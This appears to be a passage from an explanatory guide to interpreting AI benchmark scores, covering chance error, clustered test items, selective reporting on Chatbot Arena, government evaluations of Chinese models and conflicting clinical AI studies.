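A gap between two independent tests contains the chance error of both, so its standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For two scores near 77% on separate sets of 198 questions, the standard error of the gap is 4.2 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of up to 8.3 points. Waiting until the two 95% ranges no longer overlap, as some readers do, is too strict because it would take a gap of almost 12 points.

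The table gives the 95% ranges for scores near 80%. For scores near 50%, they are a quarter wider.

| Questions in each test | One score (points either way) | Gap between two independent tests (points either way) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The last column is too wide when two systems answer the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of the error cancels out in the difference. With r as the correlation between the two systems' marks on each question, the standard error becomes:

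Paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If r is 0.5, a realistic value, the range for the two GPQA Diamond scores shrinks from 8.3 to 5.9 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score, as it is when r is 0.5.

A paired comparison requires each system's result on every question. Suppose system A beats system B by 10 questions out of 198, or 5.1 points. If A alone was right on 12 questions and B alone on 2, the 95% range for the lead is about 3.6 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same headline scores could also come from counts of 20 and 10, in which case the range would be 5.4 points either way and chance could explain the lead.

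Even a very large test can fail to separate models with close scores. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. For four of the nine gaps between adjacent models, a test of that size would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one displayed.

### Variation between questions and between runs

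The tester could have drawn an easier or harder set of questions, and the model could have answered the same questions differently. Wang calls these two sources of chance data noise and prediction noise. A tester who runs every question K times and averages the results reduces only the second:

Standard error = √((variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ K) ÷ n)

The variance between questions measures how much the model's success rate differs across questions, and the variance within questions measures how much its repeated answers to the same question differ in correctness. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the two variances are 1/12 and 1/6, respectively. With 198 questions, the standard error is then 3.6 points for one run, 2.5 for four and 2.2 for sixteen, and further runs would not bring it below 2.1.

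The balance between run-to-run and question-to-question variation differs from test to test. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on the statistics of AI testing. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that guidance, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set asks about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are valid. The models' results on the table questions varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from one question to another, than their results on the argument questions. Extra runs would therefore help less with the table questions.

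Some testers set the temperature to zero so that the model repeats its answers, but Miller advises against this. On a true-or-false test, a model that gets a question right 60% of the time at a higher temperature will always get it right at zero, and one that gets it right 40% of the time will always get it wrong. In Miller's example, this removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, which extra runs can't reduce.

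Wang shows how much pairing and repeated runs can reduce the gap needed for statistical significance on HumanEval, which has 164 questions. For two models that score around 50%, the gap must be about 11 points if the tester uses neither method, about 8 points with either method alone, and 2 to 4 points with both.

When two testers run the same system on the same questions, chance can affect the gap between their scores only through variation between runs. For example, Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Even if all the variance came from answers changing between runs, the standard error would be 3.5 points for a single run and 0.9 for an average of 16. Assuming that Anthropic ran the test only once, chance would produce a gap of more than 7 points less than 5% of the time, so the 10-point gap almost certainly has another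 cause.

Epoch AI also compared eight published GPQA Diamond scores with its own and found no significant differences. This check was lenient because the standard errors, 2 to 3.2 points, include the variation expected from drawing different questions, and both sets of scores used the same questions. Of the seven scores published by the models' developers, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of seven would be higher about one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence of a consistent difference.

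### Sixteen variants of one case

The formulas so far assume that every item is independent. Items often come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, or 16 variants of one vignette. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses a correction that the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

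Effective number of items = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of items per cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Every item counts in full if ρ is 0, while each cluster counts as one item if ρ is 1.

ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate of 51.6% comes from 64 responses to four vignettes with 16 variants each. If the correlation between responses to the same vignette (ρ) were 0.9, the 64 responses would carry about as much information as four independent cases (64 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.9) ≈ 4.4).

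The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the counts needed to estimate ρ. The product under-triaged 13, 15, 5 and 0 of the 16 variants. An analysis of variance compares the variation between the vignettes (a mean square of 3.06) with the variation within them (0.114):

ρ = (3.06 − 0.114) ÷ (3.06 + 15 × 0.114) ≈ 0.62

The 64 responses then provide about as much information as six independent cases. The standard error rises from 6 to 20 points, and the 95% range widens from 39–64% to 12–91%. Even this range may be too narrow, because the four vignettes describe only two illnesses. Treating each illness as one cluster gives a ρ of 0.67 and the equivalent of about three independent cases. An estimate of ρ from so few clusters is very uncertain.

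The researchers allowed for clustering when they tested the effects of race, gender and reassurance, using a statistical model that gives each case its own baseline. The 51.6% figure is not adjusted for clustering.

The size of ρ depends on what the items share. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template, but only 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same software project. The standard deviation of scores from one draw of 100 mathematics problems to another was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% ranges that ignored the clusters contained the true score only about half the time.

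In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, ρ averaged 0.896 across 30 models. Correcting for this clustering widens the 95% range from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, so the benchmark can't separate its three leading models. On the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, treating each subject as a cluster raised Kotawala's count of unresolved gaps from four to six out of nine.

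Repeated runs of the same question also form a cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, ran each of 225 vignettes 30 times at a temperature of zero, and the answers hardly varied. Counting the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

### Where the statisticians disagree

Miller recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score, adjusting for clusters, comparing models question by question, and calculating beforehand how small a difference the test could detect. In one example, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions. The correct figure is about 727, because the stated correlation of 0.5 makes the variance of the paired difference 1/12 instead of 1/9, but that is still far more questions than GPQA Diamond has.

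Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using Miller's formulas for small tests. The formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. That error is small, and the authors agree that the formulas work for tests with thousands of questions. The problem is worse with fewer questions and most obvious at scores of 0% or 100%, where the formula gives a standard error of zero.

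ChatGPT Health under-triaged in none of its 128 responses to textbook emergencies, so the usual formula gives a range of 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods. For a count of zero, its upper limit is 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84), which is 2.9% for 128 independent responses. But the responses came from eight vignettes, and if each vignette counts as one case, the upper limit is 32%. For a score of 77% on 198 questions, the Wilson interval is 71% to 82%, almost the same as Miller's.

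Miller's adjustment for clusters also becomes unreliable when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave accurate ranges at every sample size. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results instead. For average scores, this brought the ranges close to 95% coverage even when all tasks in a sample came from one software project. Resampling clusters failed completely on such samples because each had only one cluster.

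The NIST guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) adds generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability from all the results together. In tests of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, this method gave narrower ranges than simpler methods. But it requires more assumptions about the data, and NIST says the ranges are reliable only when the statistical model suits the data. A reader with two published scores seldom has the question-level results this method needs.

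Wang also disagrees with Keller and colleagues about error bars that come only from repeated runs. Wang says it is incorrect to use them as confidence intervals, because they ignore the choice of questions, and criticises Terminal-Bench for doing so. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Repeated runs are enough to measure the uncertainty of the first but not the second. These error bars are therefore right for checking whether two testers' results on the same benchmark differ by more than chance, but too narrow for predicting how a model will do on new tasks.

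### What an error bar leaves out

These error bars don't account for differences in the system, the cases, the prompt or the grading. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's scaffold and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own, each with a 95% range of about 4 points either way. Testing on ten times as many tasks would narrow both ranges, but the gap would remain.

If a gap is larger than chance can easily explain, the earlier checks may reveal its cause. If it is smaller, chance is enough to explain it, but the two tests may still differ in important ways. For example, if one test has a stricter grader but easier questions, the two differences can cancel out and produce nearly equal scores.

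## Asking who published the number and what was left out

The formulas for chance error apply only if the tester would have published the result whatever it was. Most publishers have several results to choose from and tend to show the ones that suit them. Two publishers can therefore give opposite impressions of the same system even when all their numbers are correct.

Readers can often show that a publisher selected its results or left out details that others would need to check them, but they can rarely show why. A developer may omit a benchmark because its model did badly or because the benchmark has known faults, and the report looks the same either way.

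### How picking the best result raises a score

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good variants of a model and tests each one on 400 questions. If they score around 80%, each score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring variant will look about 3 points better than it is (1.54 × 2). The table gives the expected excess for other numbers of variants.

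| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess with a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

If all ten variants answer the same questions, only the error that differs between them counts here.

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points as well, the best of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real. Testing the winner again on new questions removes the other half.

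The same arithmetic applies to a tester who tries ten prompts and reports the best, or to an author who looks for the worst subgroup. Suppose a system fails 20% of the time in each of ten medical specialties, and the author tests 50 cases from each. The worst specialty will show a failure rate of about 29% by chance alone.

Publishing only some benchmark results can mislead readers even when every score is exact. Suppose two models have the same average score over 20 benchmarks, and each leads by 4 points on ten of them. If each developer publishes only the ten its own model wins, both will report a 4-point lead.

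### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking in which visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could test several unreleased variants there and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They couldn't see the private scores, so the counts show that both companies could choose which score to publish, but not how much either gained.

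Estimates of the gain from testing multiple variants differ widely. Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing ten variants raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points. Elsewhere they put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, although more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that its own analysis gave a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A 100-point lead on this scale means winning about 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead means just under 52%.

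Dividing each gain by the matching figure in the table shows how much the scores would have to vary to produce it. The 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, the 50-point gain 27, and Arena's 11-point gain 5. Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment that helps to choose between these values. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a range of about 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11 if these were 95% ranges. With that error, the best of 27 identical variants would look about 22 points better than it is, which is twice Arena's estimate but far below 100.

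Two identical copies of a model scored 17 points apart, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the copies' score ranges overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

Arena also argued that a benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that new votes after release soon remove the effect of a lucky score. New votes do correct chance error, but they don't help if a variant pleases Arena's voters without being better at other work, or if customers get a different variant from the one tested. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality"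 that differed from the one available to users.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. Arena needs people to trust its ranking. It says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may submit variants, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025.

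Arena has since changed some of its rules. It first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, any model that a developer tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. A developer that offers early access to a model on Arena must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

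Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, but the 2026 rules require neither. Readers should ignore small leads while a score is preliminary. Even when it no longer is, they can't tell how many variants the developer tested.

### Developers' scores when someone repeats the test

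Developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond mostly aren't inflated, even though high scores help them attract customers and investors. When Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight leading models with its own results, the largest gap was only 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, the model whose Arena entry caused so much trouble.

The 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 10 points lower in Epoch AI's test than in Anthropic's, remains an exception. Details about the settings are missing, but it is only a guess that Anthropic chose settings for their effect on the score.

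Government testers have also reproduced developers' scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST (CAISI, 2026) matched the GPQA Diamond score that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published for its model V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the scores that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had published for GPQA Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026.

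These checks cover question sets, where a developer has less freedom than on agent benchmarks because it doesn't also choose the scaffold. Epoch AI looked at only one model per company. You also can't tell from a rerun that reproduces a developer's score which other benchmarks the developer left out.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter even when the individual scores are sound. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was similar to GPT-5, then about eight months old. The table gives some of CAISI's results in per cent.

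| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | −5 |
| PortBench (software) | 44 | 60 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (visual puzzles) | 46 | 63 | −17 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | +5 |
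| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | +2 |

A publisher who showed only the five science and mathematics tests would report that V4 Pro leads by an average of 1.8 points. Over all nine tests, it trails by 4.8. CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five fields, so the puzzle test alone counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. With those weights, V4 Pro trails by 7.7 points in a simple average. (CAISI's own method estimates each model's ability from its results and the difficulty of the tasks, so it doesn't use this average.)

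CAISI says that it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance. This rules out picking tests after seeing the results, but the original choice of tests and weights still affects the outcome. CAISI also built one of the tests, PortBench, and keeps it private, which guards against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking it. V4 Pro's low score on PortBench may mean that DeepSeek's better results partly reflect familiar questions. But V4 Pro also trails by 14 points on the public hacking test, so it may simply be weaker at long tasks that require tools.

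CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI, and its wording sometimes reflects an unfavourable view of Chinese models. It titled its 2025 report on DeepSeek *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Its 2026 methods show less sign of a slant. It ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and found the model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It ran GLM-5.2 on the mathematics tests with the developer's prompt, without which scores were 5–10% lower.

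CAISI tested the capabilities of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but it favours these American models in a comparison of public products, because the public versions have those safeguards on and may score lower on hacking tasks.

Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and rated its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. The two coding claims don't directly contradict each other, because "coding" can refer to many different tests. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) at its release.

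Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides a partial check on CAISI. It estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, which agrees with CAISI's finding for hacking overall, but on longer tasks it matched the older Opus 4.5. The check is only partial because the two institutes work together and neither is Chinese.

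UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, in July 2026. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. Kimi K3's overall estimate for hacking is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error, so it can't support a claim about the model's general ability.

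News reports also measure the gap between US and Chinese AI in different units, either percentages or months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. In November, the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

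A gap of a few per cent and a lag of many months can both be correct descriptions of the same two models. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 Pro averages 2 percentage points less than GPT-5.5, because both are close to 100%. On PortBench it is 34 points behind. CAISI's overall ratings, 800 for V4 Pro and 1260 for GPT-5.5, imply that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. A percentage gap therefore means little unless the report names the benchmarks, and a lag in months also depends on how quickly the leading models were improving.

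### Vendors of clinical tools

Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health reported in *Nature Medicine* that general-purpose models did better than OpenEvidence. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence did better.

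The NYU team tested the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models scored higher on sets of 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 real questions from physicians. *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, an article by the competing vendor iatroX, gives the MedQA scores as 97.4% for Gemini, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate.

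OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed their relevant interests under the journal's rules. Even if the company's account of the request is accurate, it doesn't show that the request influenced the results.

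The company's objection about contamination is easier to assess. Peer reviewers had already warned that the general models might have trained on the public test questions, and the team added the 100 real questions in response. Contamination could explain part of the lead on MedQA and HealthBench, but is unlikely to explain the lead on the new questions. UpToDate's objection that others couldn't reproduce the sample is fair, because the researchers published only some of the real questions.

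Feng and colleagues used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. They matched each question to a specialist in its field and had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 24.7 percentage points higher than its share of losses, while GPT-5.5's was 21.1 points lower. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, completeness, source quality and ease of checking.

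Feng and colleagues don't work for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. About half of the physicians had an OpenEvidence account. The tool still led among those without one, but by a smaller margin. Feng and colleagues specified their main analysis in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check the result.

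iatroX points out that each study took its real questions from users of one kind of system. The NYU questions came from physicians who were using a general model, and Feng and colleagues' came from OpenEvidence's customers. In both cases, the kind of system that had attracted the questions won. This is a plausible source of bias, but it can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used questions from HealthBench. General models won there in the NYU study, while OpenEvidence won on accuracy by 14.1 points in the other.

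Newer general models can't explain the reversal either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies. It beat OpenEvidence in the NYU study and lost to it in the study by Feng and colleagues. OpenEvidence may have improved in the meantime. The studies also graded the HealthBench answers differently. The NYU study used a panel of AI models, while Feng and colleagues had physicians compare pairs of answers. But even if AI graders prefer general models, that seems unlikely to explain the reversal by itself, since the three general models that Feng and colleagues also used as graders mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best.

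A third company also ranked its own product first. Doximity (2026) reports that its DoxGPT gave the best answer in 61% of 1,315 comparisons in late 2025, against 26% for OpenEvidence and 10% for ChatGPT. DoxGPT's 61% needs independent confirmation. The order of OpenEvidence and ChatGPT is more informative, because Doximity had no obvious reason to favour one over the other. That order gives some support to Feng and colleagues, though for older versions of both tools.

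### Journals, press offices and news reports

Academic authors rarely sell the systems they test, but striking results, good or bad, are easier to publish and more likely to reach the news. Within 17 days in April 2026, journals published both Rao and colleagues' report of failure rates above 80% and Brodeur and colleagues' finding that a model outperformed physicians. These two papers don't show a preference for bad news about AI, and readers can't tell from them how many less striking results went unpublished.

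A team that tests a product soon after launch, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with ChatGPT Health after two days, can warn users early, but the developer may change the product before the paper appears. Journal review can also leave results out of date. The NYU team first submitted its study on 1 December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it on 12 June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the team must have tested it while the paper was under review. Feng and colleagues, who released their study as a preprint, were already testing Opus 4.8 in June.

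Press releases also leave out details that are in the papers. Those from Mass General Brigham and Mount Sinai both omitted qualifications, which made the results sound more general than they were.

News coverage of the NYU study varied in the same way. TechTarget's headline, *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, kept the limitation. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* said the general models had won, and "Not narrowly, either".

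The online digest *General-Purpose LLMs Outperform Specialised Clinical AI Tools, Nature Medicine Study Finds* (2026) misreports the study's numbers. It describes a test on 1,800 real clinical queries, but there were only 100 queries, and the 1,800 were physicians' ratings of the answers. It also gives the clinical tools' accuracy as "only around 80%", although they scored 89.6% and 88.4% on MedQA. This more than doubles Gemini's lead over OpenEvidence, from 7.8 points to about 17. Both mistakes make the study seem more impressive, but a hurried reader could have made them without meaning to exaggerate.

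## Reconciling two studies without rerunning them

Most readers can't rerun a test or regrade its answers, but they can often explain much of a disagreement from the two papers alone. This takes five steps.

1. Write each headline as a full sentence that gives the system, the cases, the question, the grading rule and any human comparison.
2. Put the differences between the two sentences in a table.
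3. Mark the differences that tend to change scores, and note the direction of each.
4. Estimate the size of each effect, preferably from other results in the same papers.
5. State what remains unexplained.

The two medical papers from April 2026 are a good worked example. Rao and colleagues found that models usually fail at listing possible diagnoses, but Brodeur and colleagues found that a model does this better than physicians. Both teams tested OpenAI's o1.

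### The headlines as full sentences

The news reports of the second study gave little detail about the test conditions. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) doesn't give the number of doctors in its headline. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives 67% for the model and 55% for "physicians". The two physicians in the study scored 55.3% and 50.0%, so Semafor reported only the higher score.

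*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint, or early version, of the journal article, describes the method more fully. The researchers randomly selected patients who came to a Boston emergency department during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The model and two specialists in internal medicine read the notes from three stages of each visit and listed up to five possible diagnoses at each stage. Neither specialist examined the patients for the study. Two other physicians had already used the complete record, including later visits, to decide what each patient had. They then graded the lists without knowing whether the model or a specialist had written them.

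The headline then becomes: "o1 read a triage nurse's notes on 76 patients who were later admitted from one Boston emergency department, and listed the right diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of them. Two internists who read the same notes did so for 55.3% and 50.0%." The preprint gives 65.8% for o1 because it included three more patients.

In the other study, Rao and colleagues tested the models on a series of cases from the Merck Manual (called the MSD Manual outside North America). One case in the series, *Cough in a 54-yr-old Man*, gives the history and physical examination, then asks which of the listed diagnoses the doctor can't yet exclude. More than one option may be right. Rao and colleagues passed an answer only if it included every right option and no wrong ones.

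The second headline becomes: "With optional reasoning and web search switched off, 21 language models worked through 29 textbook cases. When they had to identify every diagnosis a doctor could not yet rule out, more than 80% of their answers left out a right option or included a wrong one." HealthDay (2026) reports a rate above 80% for every model, which would include o1, but the article itself gives no figure beyond the word "often".

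These two sentences don't contradict each other. A list can contain the patient's actual illness and still differ from the answer key.

### Reconciling the scores within one paper

Several figures from Rao and colleagues' study also seem to conflict. The failure rate on possible diagnoses is over 80%, yet physician Peter Attia's website gives an accuracy of around 75% for the same questions. Overall accuracy is 81% to 90%, while the study's composite scores run from 0.64 to 0.78. Mass General Brigham says all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but HealthDay gives failure rates of up to 40% for final diagnoses.

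The article's "accuracy" figures must include partial credit. Accuracy was about 21 points higher on final diagnoses than on possible diagnoses. If only fully correct answers had counted, accuracy would have been below 20% on possible diagnoses, and therefore at most about 41% on final diagnoses. Accuracy on the other question types fell between these two, so overall accuracy couldn't have reached the reported 81%.

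The same statistics give a rough accuracy for each question type. The estimates below start from an overall accuracy of 85.5%, the middle of the published range, and weight each type equally.

| Type of question | Accuracy compared with testing questions (points) | Estimated accuracy (%) | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | −8 | 74 | over 80 |
| Diagnostic tests | 0 | 82 | in between |
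| Final diagnosis | +13 | 95 | under 40 |
| Management | +5 | 87 | in between |
| Other reasoning | +8 | 90 | in between |

The 74% is close to the website's figure, and the 95% fits the press release. An average of 74% can easily occur alongside a failure rate above 80% when one wrong choice fails an answer.

Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, gave one point for each option that the model judged correctly. If the 2026 study used the same rule, this explains how a model could be "more than 90%" correct and still have a failure rate much higher than 10%. At the final stage, the Merck Manuals' *Cough in a 54-yr-old Man* asks for a single diagnosis. If there are five options and the model picks the wrong one, it misjudges both that option and the correct one but still gets 60% for the other three. A model that chose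 correctly in 75% of cases would therefore score 90% (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6). With a failure rate of 40%, it would need eight options to reach 90% (1 − 0.4 × 2 ÷ 8).

The press release's 90% is therefore probably average credit rather than the share of cases the models diagnosed correctly. HealthDay's figure implies only that this share was above 60% for every model.

The composite score is lower than the accuracy for a different reason. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's five accuracies on a radar chart and measured the area of the shape they formed. This amounts to multiplying each accuracy by the one on the next axis and averaging the five products. A model with 80% accuracy on every type of question would score 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), the same as the weakest model in the study, so a composite of 0.64 doesn't mean that a model answered 64% of the questions correctly.

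Rao and colleagues designed the composite to penalise uneven performance, but the penalty here is tiny. The estimated accuracies in the table give a composite of 0.73, the same as a model would get with 85.6% accuracy on every type. The composite ranks the models in almost the same order as plain accuracy does (rank correlation 0.98).

### Which differences can explain the contrast

The table compares the questions about possible diagnoses in the first study with the triage stage of the second.

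| | Rao and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues | Could it explain the lower score in the first study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 21 models, including o1, with optional reasoning off | o1 | Partly |
| Cases | 29 textbook vignettes | 76 real patients | Unlikely |
| Information | History and physical examination | Triage nurse's notes and vital signs | Unlikely |
| Question | Which of these diagnoses can't you exclude? | What could this be? (up to five diagnoses) | Yes |
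| Successful answer | Every right option and no wrong one | Right or very close diagnosis anywhere in the list | Yes |
| Graders | One medical student per answer, with an answer key | Two physicians who didn't know the source | Can't tell |
| Human comparison | None | Two internists with the same notes | No, but it limits the conclusions |

The two scores, 67.1% and less than 20%, differ by at least 47 points, which is too much for chance to explain. Even if the first score comes from only 29 questions, with one question about possible diagnoses per vignette, its 95% range is about 15 points either way.

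The cases and the information probably worked in the opposite direction. Textbook vignettes are tidy; MSD Manuals' *Cough in a 54-yr-old Man*, for example, lists organ by organ which symptoms the patient has and which he doesn't. In the second study, o1-preview, an early version of o1, gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of 70 published cases, compared with 67.1% for o1 on real patients at triage. More information also helped o1, which reached 81.6% with the notes from admission. The models in the first study may also have seen the public vignettes in training, which would have raised their scores.

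The choice of system could explain a small part of the gap. Models that Rao and colleagues classed as reasoning models were about 4 points more accurate than the others, after adjustment for question type. The effect of turning on the optional reasoning settings is unknown, but it was probably smaller for o1 than for models whose reasoning is entirely optional, because o1 always reasons before it answers.

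The remaining differences are the question and the grading rule. Suppose the cough case offers six diagnoses. According to the answer key, a doctor can't yet exclude pneumonia, influenza, bronchitis or a blood clot in the lung, but can exclude asthma and heart failure. A model that picks pneumonia, influenza and bronchitis gets five of the six options right, so it scores 83% with partial credit. It fails under Rao and colleagues' rule because it left out the blood clot. If the patient turns out to have pneumonia, the same list is a complete success under Brodeur and colleagues' rule.

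Changing what counts as correct shifts scores enough to account for the gap. In the first study, the estimated score falls from 74% with partial credit to less than 20% when only fully correct answers count. In the second, o1-preview scores 52% on 143 published cases if its first diagnosis must be right, 78.3% if the right diagnosis can appear anywhere in its list, and 97.9% if helpful or very close diagnoses also count.

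Brodeur and colleagues also ran a test closer to Rao and colleagues' question. They measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor must consider, o1-preview listed in each of 18 teaching cases. The median was 92%, so at least nine of the 18 lists left out at least one such diagnosis. Under an all-or-nothing rule, o1-preview would therefore have failed at least half of the cases, even without a penalty for wrong additions.

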